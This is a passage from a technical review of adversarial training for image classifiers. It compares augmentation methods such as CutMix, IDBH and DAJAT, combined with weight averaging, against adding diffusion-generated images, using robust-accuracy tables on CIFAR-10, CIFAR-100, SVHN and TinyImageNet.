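Step 2 is the least certain, and the evidence for it is the least direct. Adversarial training makes a network's output change smoothly with the image, but the approximation requires the output to change almost linearly with the weights, which is a different property.

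Without weight averaging, robust accuracy fell after the learning-rate cut with pad-and-crop and Cutout but stayed level with MixUp and CutMix. MixUp's best single checkpoint had much lower robust accuracy than pad-and-crop's, but its averaged model had higher robust accuracy. This is easier to explain if augmentation keeps later checkpoints useful for averaging than if it simply makes each checkpoint better.

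To check whether the snapshots differ, Rebuffi and colleagues compared three from the same CutMix run, saved after 34,000, 36,000 and 38,000 steps. Their robust accuracies were almost identical, at 53.17%, 53.06% and 52.93%. But on the 10,000 test images, each snapshot made on average 888 errors that neither of the other two made, nearly a fifth of its total errors.

The figure of 888 probably overstates the diversity that averaging can exploit. The snapshots are 2,000 steps apart, about 20 epochs, but weights more than 2,000 steps old make up only 13.5% of an average with a decay rate of 0.999, so most of the averaging is between weights that are closer together and probably more alike. An attacker can also design one perturbation against the averaged model, which may therefore still misclassify an image that fooled a single snapshot. There is also no matching count for pad-and-crop, which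 would be needed to show that CutMix makes snapshots more diverse as well as keeping them equally accurate.

Ensembles of separately trained models give more direct evidence about diversity. Averaging the predictions of two pad-and-crop models gave 55.69%, compared with 54.44% for one model with averaged weights. Two CutMix models reached 56.35%, a gain of 3.82 points over a single model, which implies that the single model scored about 52.5%. That is too low for a CutMix model with averaged weights, so the two gains are not quite comparable. Measured against a pad-and-crop model without weight averaging, which scored 53.66%, the pad-and-crop gain is 2.03 points, still well below 3.82.

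In these results, CutMix beats pad-and-crop only with weight averaging. Without averaging, CutMix reaches about 52.5% and pad-and-crop reaches 53.66%. Averaging adds about 5 points to CutMix and 0.8 to pad-and-crop. A single CutMix run with averaging reaches 57.50%, which is higher than an ensemble of two separate CutMix models, and it needs half the training and half the computation at test time.

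One result fits the explanation less well. With no augmentation at all, not even cropping, averaging raised robust accuracy from 42.27% to 49.74%. Overfitting should be at its worst in that setting, so under this explanation the gain from averaging should be small, but it was the largest of all. Averaging may help there by smoothing out a very erratic run.

### The decay rate

Rebuffi and colleagues tried seven decay rates from 0.9 to 0.999 on WRN-28-10, which offers another test of the explanation. With CutMix, robust accuracy rose with the decay rate across the whole range, whereas with pad-and-crop it peaked at a decay rate of 0.9925 and then fell. The best weight average for pad-and-crop therefore spans only about 133 steps, or 1.4 epochs, while the best for CutMix spans at least 10 epochs.

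The ensemble argument predicts this, because a longer average includes more diverse snapshots. With CutMix, the added snapshots do no harm because the older and newer ones are equally good. With pad-and-crop, a longer average also includes more of the decline. Comparing the two at a shared rate of 0.999 therefore slightly favours CutMix, while using 0.9925 from a tuned pad-and-crop recipe will understate what CutMix can do.

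Huang, Flinth and Gerken (2026), in *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging*, give a mathematical account of a similar effect in ordinary training. Stochastic weight averaging takes a plain mean of snapshots from late in training instead of a running average that favours recent ones. They model the weights near the end of training as a point that random noise keeps pushing away from a minimum of the loss and that the gradient keeps pulling back:

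dθ = −Hθ dt + P dW

Here the minimum is at θ = 0. H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and P dW is the noise from drawing random batches. If the snapshots are far enough apart to be independent, averaging T of them divides the variance of the noise by T. Since the loss near the minimum is quadratic in θ, the expected excess loss also falls by a factor of T.

Snapshots taken at every step are strongly correlated, and the gain is then smaller. For a well-fitted classifier, they find that averaging over a long time T divides the excess loss by approximately

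R(T) = (T/2) · Tr(H) / N(1/T)

Tr(H) is the total curvature over all directions, and N(1/T) is the number of directions with curvature well above 1/T. In flatter directions, the weights drift too slowly for averaging to cancel the noise. The factor still grows without limit as T increases.

Huang, Flinth and Gerken's main result concerns augmentations that are symmetries, such as quarter-turn rotations of images whose labels do not depend on orientation. A network trained on rotated copies respects the symmetry only approximately. They prove that when very wide networks are averaged, the part of the loss caused by breaking the symmetry falls by a larger factor than the total loss. They confirmed the effect on five image datasets with several kinds of network and on a molecular classification task.

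This supports the idea that averaging and augmentation can reinforce each other, but only by analogy. CutMix is not a symmetry, since it combines two images and changes the label. Adversarially trained networks are also far from well fitted. The WRN-28-10 above still misclassifies more than 40% of test images under attack. The model does explain why overfitting limits the benefit of averaging. Averaging cancels random movement around a fixed point, but if the late snapshots have all moved in the same harmful direction, the average has too, and adding more snapshots won't remove the error.

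### Why patches work better than blends

MixUp also prevents robust overfitting, so snapshot stability alone cannot explain why it gained only about 1 point while CutMix gained 3. The best settings for each method suggest that large changes to an image can help as long as they are confined to one area. MixUp did best with α = 0.2, which leaves most images close to an original, and robust accuracy fell steadily as α increased. Cutout and CutMix did best with windows about 20 pixels wide, which cover up to 39% of the image.

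Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in low-level features such as edges and textures. A MixUp image with λ = 0.7 has a faint second picture throughout, and the first picture's edges lose 30% of their contrast. The attacker can still change each pixel by up to 8 levels, so the perturbation is larger relative to what remains of each picture. With CutMix, every pixel outside the seam has its original neighbours at full contrast. Adversarial examples are already hard for the network to fit, and MixUp with a high α makes fitting hard enough that the network underfits.

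This also helps explain MixUp's poor results in 2020. Rice and colleagues had preferred α = 1.4, which is sensible for suppressing overfitting in a single set of weights. In the experiments of Rebuffi and colleagues, MixUp with weight averaging reached 55.61% at α = 0.1 but only 53.75% at α = 1.4, below the 54.44% of pad-and-crop. Adding weight averaging to the 2020 setting would therefore not have been enough to make MixUp look useful.

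Tests of individual RandAugment operations partly support the explanation, though only severe colour changes did harm. Inverting the colours gave robust accuracy 5 to 7 points below that of the median operation, and posterizing gave up to 4 points below. Changing the contrast or brightness also alters pixel values everywhere, but at low strength it scored about a point above the median. These scores come from the 1,024 held-out images, where a single image changes the score by 0.1 points, so only the large losses are clear.

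*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025), a theoretical paper, gives different advice about distance from the original image. It recommends augmentations that densely fill the region close to each image, and suggests combining two augmentations when one covers a region the other misses. For adversarial training it proposes AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of the same picture, producing images both near to and far from the original. The main goal is to withstand large changes in the test data, such as noise, blur or bad weather, which adversarially trained networks handle poorly.

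That goal can conflict with robust accuracy. When Addepalli and colleagues replaced the default augmentation with AugMix on ResNet-18, robust accuracy fell from 50.00% to 48.84%. They measured it with GAMA, a gradient-based attack that typically gives scores about 0.2 points higher than AutoAttack does.

### TrivialAugment and IDBH

Li and Spratling aimed to show that augmentation could outperform early stopping without weight averaging. They tested a range of augmentations on two fairly small networks, using plain adversarial training instead of TRADES. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the best checkpoint, without and with weight averaging. AutoAugment and TrivialAugment both include Cutout.

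| Augmentation | PreActResNet-18 | PreActResNet-18, averaged | WRN-34-1 | WRN-34-1, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pad-and-crop with flips | 48.21% | 49.18% | 45.11% | 45.71% |
| Cutout | 49.18% | 50.18% | 45.22% | 45.74% |
| CutMix | 49.73% | 50.57% | 45.10% | 45.27% |
| AutoAugment | 49.15% | 49.53% | 42.62% | 43.44% |
| TrivialAugment | 48.83% | 49.25% | 42.06% | 42.79% |
| IDBH, weak | 50.34% | 51.73% | – | – |
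| IDBH, strong | 50.74% | 51.49% | – | – |
| IDBH for WRN-34-1 | – | – | 46.15% | 46.70% |

TrivialAugment did poorly. On PreActResNet-18 it gained 0.6 points without weight averaging and almost nothing with it. On WRN-34-1, a very narrow network, it lost about 3 points of robust accuracy in both cases, and without averaging it also lost 5 points of clean accuracy. TrivialAugment has nothing to tune, which is a weakness here because its strengths can't be lowered for a network that can't handle them.

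The results also complicate the ensemble explanation. On PreActResNet-18, averaging added 0.84 points to CutMix and 0.97 to the default augmentation, so CutMix helped about equally with and without averaging. CutMix also still overfitted with averaging, falling from 50.57% at the best checkpoint to 47.50% at the end. The large benefit that Rebuffi and colleagues got from combining the two may therefore depend on conditions that Li and Spratling did not have, such as a wide network and the TRADES loss.

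IDBH was the best augmentation in every column. Its design came from separate experiments on hardness and diversity. As the images became harder, robust overfitting always decreased, but accuracy passed through up to three stages. With some operations, both clean and robust accuracy rose at first. Next, clean accuracy fell while robust accuracy continued to rise. Finally, both fell because the network could no longer fit the training images. When this happened depended strongly on the network's size.

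Increasing diversity at the same hardness did not have this drawback. Li and Spratling applied one operation to each image, drawn from a pool of up to ten of roughly equal hardness, and both kinds of accuracy rose with the size of the pool. Cutting a window from a new place each time also worked far better than always cutting it from the same place. Replacing pad-and-crop with the more varied Cropshift in IDBH added 0.59 points, with or without weight averaging.

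On WRN-34-10, plain adversarial training had a best score of 53.42%, and IDBH raised it to 55.83%. Adding weight averaging to IDBH raised the best score to 57.70%, but the score fell to 54.10% by the end of training, so early stopping was still essential. When adversarial weight perturbation, the method of Wu, Xia and Wang, was added as well, the best score was 58.16% and the final score was 58.13%. Before each update, this method shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss and computes the gradient there, which steers training towards weights that tolerate small changes.

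This is practically the same as the 58.09% that Rebuffi and colleagues obtained on the same network, WRN-34-10, with CutMix, a quite different augmentation scheme. The two recipes also differ in loss, training schedule and attack, so the comparison doesn't show which augmentation is better.

IDBH has a clearer advantage on SVHN, for which it has its own settings. On PreActResNet-18, it raised the best robust accuracy from 47.48% to 54.56% and the final accuracy from 40.86% to 54.09%. CutMix had gained only half a point on SVHN, but it started from a higher baseline of 56.83%, on a larger network with weight averaging. On TinyImageNet, where Li and Spratling reused the CIFAR-10 settings, IDBH raised the best accuracy by only 1.1 points.

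### AutoAugment and DAJAT

The studies disagree about AutoAugment. Rebuffi and colleagues found a gain of 1.2 points on WRN-28-10, and Li and Spratling found a gain of 0.9 on PreActResNet-18 but a loss of 2.5 on WRN-34-1. Addepalli and colleagues found losses of 1.9 points on ResNet-18 and 1.6 on WRN-34-10. Network size explains the result on WRN-34-1 but not the rest. The first two studies also used different training methods from Addepalli and colleagues. Li and Spratling's version includes Cutout, which on its own gained 1.0 point on the same network.

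Some of the earlier enthusiasm for AutoAugment came from evaluating it with weak attacks. Li and Spratling found that its AutoAttack accuracy at the end of training was 48.71%, only half a point above the default augmentation with early stopping, even though it appeared to improve robustness greatly under PGD. The 10-step PGD attack was unreliable enough that early stopping based on it selected a checkpoint less robust than the final one. This is a risk for any policy augmentation in a recipe that uses a short PGD attack for early stopping.

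Addepalli and colleagues explain the losses with a standard bound from the theory of learning on one kind of data and testing on another:

error on test images ≤ error on augmented images + ½ · distance between the two + λ

The distance measures how easily a classifier could tell the two kinds of image apart, and λ is the error of the best single classifier on both kinds combined. Augmentation can lower the first term by reducing overfitting, but it increases the distance, and λ is larger for a small network. The task is hard for a ResNet-18. After training with AutoAugment, it withstood attack on only 43.22% of AutoAugment images, while the default model withstood attack on 50.00% of ordinary images.

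Their remedy, DAJAT, is the design described earlier, which uses one plain and two AutoAugment versions of each image and separate batch-normalisation layers. The comparison below is with TRADES plus adversarial weight perturbation and weight averaging. Both methods train for 110 epochs, and robust accuracy is measured against AutoAttack.

| Dataset and network | Clean, baseline | Clean, DAJAT | Robust, baseline | Robust, DAJAT |
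|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 80.41% | 85.99% | 49.67% | 51.48% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 85.10% | 88.90% | 55.87% | 56.96% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 59.88% | 66.84% | 25.52% | 27.32% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 62.73% | 68.74% | 29.59% | 31.30% |
| ImageNette, ResNet-18 | 82.03% | 86.01% | 56.89% | 62.31% |

The gain in robust accuracy is largest on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with far fewer images than CIFAR-10. DAJAT takes about as long per epoch as the baseline because its attacks are shorter. Across three reruns on ResNet-18, robust accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.07 points, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

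Longer training accounts for part of these gains, however. When the baseline ran for 200 epochs, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 rose to 51.45%, level with the shorter DAJAT run. Its clean accuracy remained lower, at 81.99% against 85.99% for that DAJAT run. With 200 epochs and stronger attacks, DAJAT's robust accuracy improved to 52.50% on ResNet-18 and 57.81% on WRN-34-10. The longer WRN-34-10 run also raised accuracy on images with common corruptions, such as noise and blur, from 75.83% to 80.12%.

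The separate normalisation layers are essential. Robust accuracy on ResNet-18 fell from 51.81% to 43.57% with three AutoAugment versions per image and a single set of layers. Applying AutoAugment to half of each batch and the default augmentation to the other half made no difference on ResNet-18 and lost 1.4 points on WRN-34-10. With the full method, the results for Cutout, colour jitter and AutoAugment were within about 0.1 points of one another. The good results with strong colour changes are evidence against the view that augmentation for adversarial training must always preserve low-level features, but they required changing the network as well as the data loader.

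### How far the CutMix gain depends on the implementation

One possible objection to the CutMix results is that they come from one group with its own code and unusually long training. Results from Addepalli and colleagues partly support this objection. When they added CutMix to their own recipe on ResNet-18, robust accuracy dropped from 50.00% to 41.57%. They then switched to a public PyTorch reimplementation of Rebuffi and colleagues' method and reached 49.18%, using PreActResNet-18 and 200 epochs.

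They traced the improvement to two details by undoing each in turn:

| CutMix on PreActResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (GAMA) |
|---|---|---|
| Swish activation, no weight decay on batch normalisation | 81.67% | 49.18% |
| ReLU instead of Swish | 81.03% | 46.60% |
| Weight decay on batch normalisation as well | 70.66% | 36.36% |

Weight decay pulls parameters towards zero at each update. Most frameworks apply it to every parameter by default, including those of batch normalisation. In this test, that default lowered the score by almost 13 points, four times the gain from CutMix on WRN-28-10. ReLU, the usual activation function, sets negative signals to zero. Using it instead of the smoother Swish lowered the score by 2.6 points.

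These tests show that a poor CutMix score from a new codebase is weak evidence against CutMix. Neither detail explains the original result, since Rebuffi and colleagues used the same activation function and training code for CutMix and pad-and-crop. The tests also don't show that CutMix is more sensitive to such details than pad-and-crop, because Addepalli and colleagues did not publish matching pad-and-crop runs with ReLU or with the extra weight decay.

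Training length also matters. Rebuffi and colleagues supplied Addepalli and colleagues with results for a WRN-34-10 trained for 110 epochs instead of 400. CutMix scored 57.60% against a 40-step PGD attack, 0.68 points above TRADES without it (56.92%). Over 400 epochs, the gain on the same architecture was 2.96 points under AA+MT. The attacks differ, but a larger gain from longer training makes sense because patched images take longer to fit, and weight averaging benefits most from a long stretch of training in which the snapshots stay equally good. Li and Spratling also trained CutMix for longer than their other augmentations so that it would converge.

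Self-ensemble adversarial training, another weight-averaging method, gives similar results. In the AutoAttack figures that Addepalli and colleagues collected, adding CutMix lowered its robust accuracy on ResNet-18 from 51.3% to 49.1% and raised it on WRN-34-10 from 55.67% to 56.03%. The 3-point gain is therefore best read as what CutMix can add to a wide network with long training, a high decay rate and suitable code, and a ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs may gain nothing.

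## Judging how much of the generated-data gain augmentation can replace

CutMix with weight averaging and a million generated images each improve on the same pad-and-crop baseline. Dividing one gain by the other gives the share of the generated-data gain that CutMix recovers:

share = (CutMix − baseline) / (generated images − baseline)

Each term is a robust accuracy. A share of 50% means that CutMix improves on the baseline by half as much as generated images do. The two methods may still correct different errors, and testing this requires runs that combine them.

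Rebuffi and colleagues measured all three quantities under AA+MT, using the CutMix runs already described and 1 million DDPM images. Numbers in brackets are gains over the baseline in points, and rows use the ℓ∞ limit unless marked ℓ2.

| Dataset and network | Baseline | CutMix | 1 million DDPM images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 54.44% | 57.50% (+3.06) | 60.73% (+6.29) | 49% |
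| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 57.17% | 60.07% (+2.90) | 63.58% (+6.41) | 45% |
| CIFAR-10 (ℓ2), WRN-28-10 | 72.56% | 76.12% (+3.56) | 77.37% (+4.81) | 74% |
| CIFAR-10 (ℓ2), WRN-70-16 | 74.50% | 76.66% (+2.16) | 78.31% (+3.81) | 57% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 28.75% | 30.50% (+1.75) | 31.23% (+2.48) | 71% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 30.62% | 33.24% (+2.62) | 33.93% (+3.31) | 79% |
| SVHN, WRN-28-10 | 56.83% | 57.32% (+0.49) | 60.90% (+4.07) | 12% |

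Augmentation can replace only a small share of the gain on SVHN because CutMix suits that dataset badly. The share is high on CIFAR-100 mainly because the DDPM images add so little there, and wrong labels may be one reason. The classifier that labels the images is 95.68% accurate on CIFAR-10 but only 79.98% on CIFAR-100. When Gowal and colleagues labelled the CIFAR-10 images with a deliberately poor classifier (74.47% accurate), robust accuracy on WRN-28-10 fell from 60.73% to 58.15%, only 0.65 points above CutMix.

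The CIFAR-100 shares are also the least precise, because they divide one small gain by another. In ten reruns on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy varied by about 0.4 points with pad-and-crop and 0.2 with CutMix. An error of 0.4 points in the CutMix score would change the share by 6 percentage points in the first row of the table and by 16 in the CIFAR-100 row for the same network. The share also depends on the choice of attack. For WRN-70-16 on CIFAR-100, it falls from 79% to 69% under AutoAttack, with scores of 30.03% for a baseline published in 2020, 32.43% for CutMix and 33.49% for DDPM images.

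Comparing only robust accuracy understates the benefit of CutMix, because models trained with it have higher clean accuracy than models trained with DDPM images in all seven rows. The difference is only 0.1 to 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ and on SVHN, but on CIFAR-100 it is 3.8 points for WRN-28-10 and 5.3 for WRN-70-16. Choosing CutMix over DDPM images for WRN-70-16 on CIFAR-100 would lower robust accuracy by 0.7 points.

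### The share falls as generation improves

A million DDPM images were the best generated data available in early 2021. The next table compares CutMix's gain of 3.06 points with the gains from weaker and stronger sources of images, all for WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞. The weakest source is a multivariate Gaussian fitted to each class, which produces extremely blurry images. VDVAE is a variational autoencoder, and BigGAN and StyleGAN2 are generative adversarial networks. Both kinds of generator predate diffusion models. The figures come from Rebuffi and colleagues, Gowal and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues.

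| Added images | Robust accuracy | Gain | CutMix gain as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million, Gaussian fit | 55.37% | +0.93 | 329% |
| 1 million, VDVAE | 55.51% | +1.07 | 286% |
| 1 million, BigGAN | 55.99% | +1.55 | 197% |
| 1 million, EDM with only 5 sampling steps | 57.78% | +3.34 | 92% |
| 1 million, StyleGAN2 | 58.17% | +3.73 | 82% |
| 1 million, DDPM | 60.73% | +6.29 | 49% |
| 500,000 real photographs | 63.05% | +8.61 | 36% |
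| 1 million, EDM, 400 epochs | 63.35% | +8.91 | 34% |
| 100 million, DDPM, 2,000 epochs | 63.38% | +8.94 | 34% |
| 50 million, EDM, 1,600 epochs | 67.17% | +12.73 | 24% |
| 20 million, EDM, 2,400 epochs | 67.31% | +12.87 | 24% |

CutMix beats the three weakest generators and comes close to StyleGAN2, so it is a serious alternative when the available generator is poor. Its gain is about half that from 1 million DDPM images and about a quarter of that in the strongest EDM runs. A WRN-28-10 that Gowal and colleagues trained on DDPM samples, with no real images in the batch, reached 58.43%, almost a point more than CutMix on real images.

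The decline is similar or steeper in other settings. With 50 million EDM images, the share is 21% for WRN-70-16 on CIFAR-10, 32% for WRN-28-10 under ℓ2 and 7% on SVHN. On CIFAR-100, where CutMix had looked strongest, WRN-70-16 reaches 42.67% with 50 million EDM images, which lowers the share under AutoAttack from 69% to 19%. EDM generates images for a requested class, so the unreliable labelling classifier no longer limits the result. Generation also helps small networks more than augmentation does. ResNet-18 gained 1.8 points from CutMix and about 8 from 100 million DDPM images, a share of 22%.

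Much of the improvement in the last two rows of the table comes from longer training. In 400-epoch runs with a batch size of 512, Wang and colleagues gained only 0.9 points by going from 1 million EDM images to 20 million. With 20 million images and a batch size of 2,048, extending training from 400 epochs to 2,400 raised robust accuracy from 63.69% to 67.31%. The extra epochs help only because there are enough images. Without generated images, doubling the epochs to 800 lowered the best checkpoint's robust accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%.

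CutMix might also benefit from longer training, since the robust accuracy of the averaged CutMix model was still rising at the end of the 400-epoch runs of Rebuffi and colleagues. The 24% share therefore comes from comparing a long run with generated images to a CutMix run that may have stopped early. But CutMix would have to gain another 9.8 points to catch up, and nothing in the published curves suggests a gain that large.

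### TinyImageNet and the value of outside data

TinyImageNet results are available for a generator trained only on the classifier's training set and for generators trained on more data. TinyImageNet has 100,000 training images, or 500 per class, while the full ImageNet has about 1.3 million, including many more images of the same 200 classes. All runs use WRN-28-10.

| Training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gain over own baseline |
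|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix, no generated images | 53.69% | 23.83% | +2.00 |
| 1 million images, EDM trained on TinyImageNet | 53.62% | 23.40% | +1.84 |
| 1 million images, DDPM trained on ImageNet | 60.95% | 26.66% | +5.10 |
| 1 million images, EDM trained on ImageNet | 65.19% | 31.30% | +9.74 |

The gains are calculated from two baselines because Rebuffi and colleagues measured 21.83% for pad-and-crop and Gowal and colleagues measured 21.56%. Wang and colleagues compare their results with the 21.56% figure.

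CutMix and the generator restricted to TinyImageNet perform about equally well. CutMix's lead of 0.43 points is about the size of the sampling error in either score, and the two scores come from different attacks. The CutMix score is from AA+MT. On CIFAR-100, CutMix models scored 0.7 to 0.8 points higher under AA+MT than under AutoAttack, and a similar difference here would put CutMix slightly behind. Both runs trained for 400 epochs with a batch size of 512.

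Training the EDM generator on ImageNet instead of TinyImageNet raises the result by 7.9 points, from 23.40% to 31.30%. That increase is four times the gain from either CutMix or the generator trained only on TinyImageNet. If ImageNet can be used, 31.30% is the figure to compare with CutMix. For a dataset similar to TinyImageNet in size and variety, with no larger related dataset available, 23.40% is the better guide, and CutMix gives about the same result without a generator.

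### Differences in training between the runs

A share computed from published figures mixes the effect of the images with the effect of the training recipe. The runs behind the CIFAR-10 shares differ in almost every setting:

| Setting | CutMix alone | DDPM, as Rebuffi and colleagues describe it | DDPM, as Gowal and colleagues describe it | EDM, 20 million images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 400 | 800 | 400 | 2,400 |
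| Batch size | 512 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Weight updates | 39,000 | 39,000 | 19,500 | 58,600 |
| Images processed | 20 million | 40 million | 20 million | 120 million |
| Learning rate | One tenfold cut | Cosine decay | Cosine decay | Cosine decay |
| Averaging decay rate | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Attack | AA+MT | AA+MT | AA+MT | AutoAttack |

The two middle columns almost certainly describe the same models. The two papers share most of their authors, and their CIFAR-10 results with 1 million DDPM images are identical to two decimal places for both networks and both threat models. However, one paper reports 800 epochs and the other 400.

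The evidence favours 400 epochs. Gowal and colleagues also report about 19,000 weight updates, which agrees with 400 epochs at a batch size of 1,024. They report that training a WRN-28-10 took 2.5 hours on 32 TPU cores. Rebuffi and colleagues report the same time on the same hardware for 400 epochs without generated images, whereas 800 epochs should have taken nearly twice as long. The paper that gives 800 is also older, and its abstract refers readers to two later papers with improved results and clarity. Wang and colleagues nevertheless list 800 epochs for these runs in their comparison tables.

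If 400 epochs is right, the CutMix and DDPM runs processed the same number of images, and the 49% share is a fairer comparison than it appears from the older account. The 400-epoch EDM run would then also be the closest match for judging how much a better diffusion model adds over DDPM. It reached 63.35%, about 2.6 points higher.

The learning-rate schedule seems to matter little for the baseline. Wang and colleagues trained without generated images using cosine decay and an averaging decay rate of 0.995, and their best checkpoint scored 54.37%, compared with 54.44% under the other schedule. CutMix has not been checked in this way, and it might respond differently to cosine decay because it does better with a longer average.

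### How close the new images are to the old ones

Augmentation may recover only part of the gain because its images stay too close to the originals. Rebuffi and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. Take 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images and the 10,000 test images.
2. Produce 10,000 new images with the method under study.
3. Pass all 30,000 through a pretrained network whose internal signals approximate how similar two pictures look to a person (a measure called LPIPS), and compress the output to 100 numbers per image.
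4. For each new image, find its nearest neighbour and record whether that is a training image, a test image or another new image.

Each cell gives the percentages of new images whose nearest neighbour is a training image, a test image or another new image. Fresh photographs of the same ten classes should fall about equally into these three groups. An image that only repeats the training set will have a training image as its nearest neighbour. Gowal and colleagues repeated the measurement with features from Inception, another pretrained network.

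| New images | LPIPS features | Inception features |
|---|---|---|
| MixUp | 96 / 0 / 4 | 90 / 4 / 6 |
| Cutout | 94 / 0 / 6 | 65 / 3 / 31 |
| CutMix | 84 / 4 / 12 | 60 / 7 / 32 |
| AutoAugment | – | 67 / 6 / 27 |
| RandAugment | – | 61 / 9 / 30 |
| DDPM, most confidently classified images | 22 / 20 / 58 | – |
| DDPM, no selection | 31 / 26 / 42 | 29 / 29 / 42 |
| Additional real photographs | 30 / 29 / 41 | – |

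CutMix images are about 19 times as likely to be nearest to a training image as to a test image. DDPM samples are almost equally likely to be nearest to either, so the model is generating new images of the same kind rather than copying its training images.

The papers also disagree about whether the DDPM images were filtered, and the two DDPM rows reflect this. Rebuffi and colleagues describe keeping only the DDPM images that a classifier scored highest, whereas Gowal and colleagues describe filtering only the BigGAN and VDVAE images. The LPIPS figures fit these descriptions, since they are nearly the same in both papers for BigGAN and VDVAE but differ by up to 16 percentage points for DDPM. Selecting confidently classified images apparently makes them more alike, since more of them have another generated image as their nearest neighbour.

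The method has several weaknesses as a measure of usefulness. The result for an augmentation depends heavily on which features are used. Cutout's training share drops from 94% to 65% when Inception replaces LPIPS. The originals also appear to be among the 10,000 training images used for comparison, since otherwise there would be no reason for so many Cutout images to be closest to a training image. For augmentations, then, the test largely measures whether the network can still match an edited picture to its source. A nearest neighbour among the new images is also ambiguous, because those images could be near-duplicates of one another or unlike any real picture. The measurement also leaves out labels, which CutMix changes along with the picture.

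Closeness to test images also does not predict which augmentation works best. RandAugment has a higher test share than CutMix under Inception features (9% against 7%), but it gave lower robust accuracy on WRN-28-10. Cutout has a slightly lower test share than MixUp under both sets of features, but it gave higher robust accuracy.

A second statistic from Gowal and colleagues makes the gap look much smaller. They matched every new image to its nearest test image and counted how many different test images received at least one match. DDPM samples reached 49% of the test set, CutMix images 46% and real training images 52%. By this count, CutMix images cover the test set almost as widely as DDPM samples, even though each one is close to its source. Gowal and colleagues advise caution about both statistics because distance in Inception features is inaccurate. The measurements support the broad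 claim that generation adds images that editing cannot, but they are too crude to explain a specific share of the gain, such as 49% or 74%.

### The cost of generating images

CutMix takes almost no computation and no storage. Generated images require a trained diffusion model, the sampling itself and disk space.

For CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues generated 5 million images, using 20 sampling steps for each, and selected 1 million. That is 100 million steps, each requiring at least one forward pass through the diffusion model. Training a classifier for 400 epochs with a 10-step attack takes at least 220 million forward and backward passes. The networks differ in size, so the comparison is rough, but sampling with EDM should take at most the same order of magnitude of compute as one adversarial training run. The original DDPM sampler takes 1,000 steps per image, 50 times as many.

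Reducing the number of steps has limited benefit because it lowers robust accuracy, from 63.35% with 20 steps to 62.81% with 10 and 57.78% with 5. The drop at 5 steps removes nearly all of the advantage over CutMix. Using more than 20 steps did not help.

A million uncompressed CIFAR images take up about 3 gigabytes, and 100 million take up about 300. Gowal and colleagues published their generated datasets, so anyone working on a standard benchmark can skip generating images. The long training behind the strongest results is the computationally demanding part, since 2,400 epochs take six times the computation of 400.

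A new dataset also requires training a diffusion model, and a modest effort may produce a mediocre one. In *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, Kua and Song (2026) trained a DDPM on CIFAR-10 with a fixed, moderate budget and obtained an FID of 11.0, compared with about 3.2 for a carefully tuned one. FID measures the difference between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better.

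### A comparison in ordinary training

Kua and Song also made the most direct recent comparison of the two kinds of augmentation, though only for clean accuracy in non-adversarial training. They trained four kinds of generator on each classifier's own training set and added the generated samples to the real images. As a control, they instead added the same number of traditionally augmented images, which on CIFAR meant RandAugment followed by a crop and a flip. All runs, including those with only real images, also used basic augmentation during training.

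The control matters because training ran for a fixed number of epochs, each covering the whole enlarged dataset. Adding images therefore also added weight updates, so some of the apparent benefit of generated images could come from longer training. The table shows clean accuracy with one added image per real image. ViT and Swin-T are vision transformers, and ConvNeXt-V2 is a modern convolutional network.

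| Dataset and network | Real images only | Best generator | Traditional augmentation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.85% | 94.51% | 95.11% | – |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 85.44% | 89.09% | 87.60% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, Swin-T | 87.67% | 90.56% | 89.73% | 71% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt-V2 | 82.52% | 86.90% | 85.77% | 74% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 76.66% | 75.93% | 76.85% | – |
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 58.69% | 63.07% | 61.29% | 59% |
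| CIFAR-100, Swin-T | 58.66% | 64.47% | 61.41% | 47% |
| CIFAR-100, ConvNeXt-V2 | 41.92% | 51.43% | 46.55% | 49% |

On three networks, traditional augmentation recovers between 47% and 74% of the gain from the best of the four generators. On ResNet-18, every generator lowers accuracy, while traditional augmentation raises it slightly. With only a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, generators raise ResNet-18's accuracy from 84.20% to as much as 86.26%, but traditional augmentation raises it to 87.25%. The comparison slightly disadvantages traditional augmentation, because Kua and Song created the augmented images once, before training, instead of drawing new versions in every epoch.

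They also derive an upper limit on the classifier's excess risk, meaning how far its expected error exceeds that of the best classifier of its kind. With n real images and α generated images for each real one, the limit has the form

excess risk ≲ (2α / (1+α)) · d + √( log(1/δ) / ((1+α)n) ) + further terms

Here d is the total variation distance between real and generated images, which is 0 if they follow the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap. The limit holds with probability 1−δ. Adding generated images increases the first term and reduces the second. On CIFAR-10, with n = 45,000, the second term can shrink only by an amount on the order of 1/√n, or 0.005. The classifiers' errors show that d is at least 0.03 to 0.10 for the three better generators. By this formula, generated images should not have helped, yet they raised accuracy by about 3 to 4 points on three of the networks.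 The formula therefore does not predict the size of the gain.

The simpler point in the same analysis that a classifier cannot improve by more than the gap between it and the best classifier of its kind also applies to adversarial training. A ResNet-18 with 95% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 has little room to improve, while a WRN-28-10 with 54% robust accuracy has much more. This may be why generated images add 6 to 13 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, even though they lower the clean accuracy of a good, ordinarily trained classifier.

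## Adding an augmentation to one million generated images

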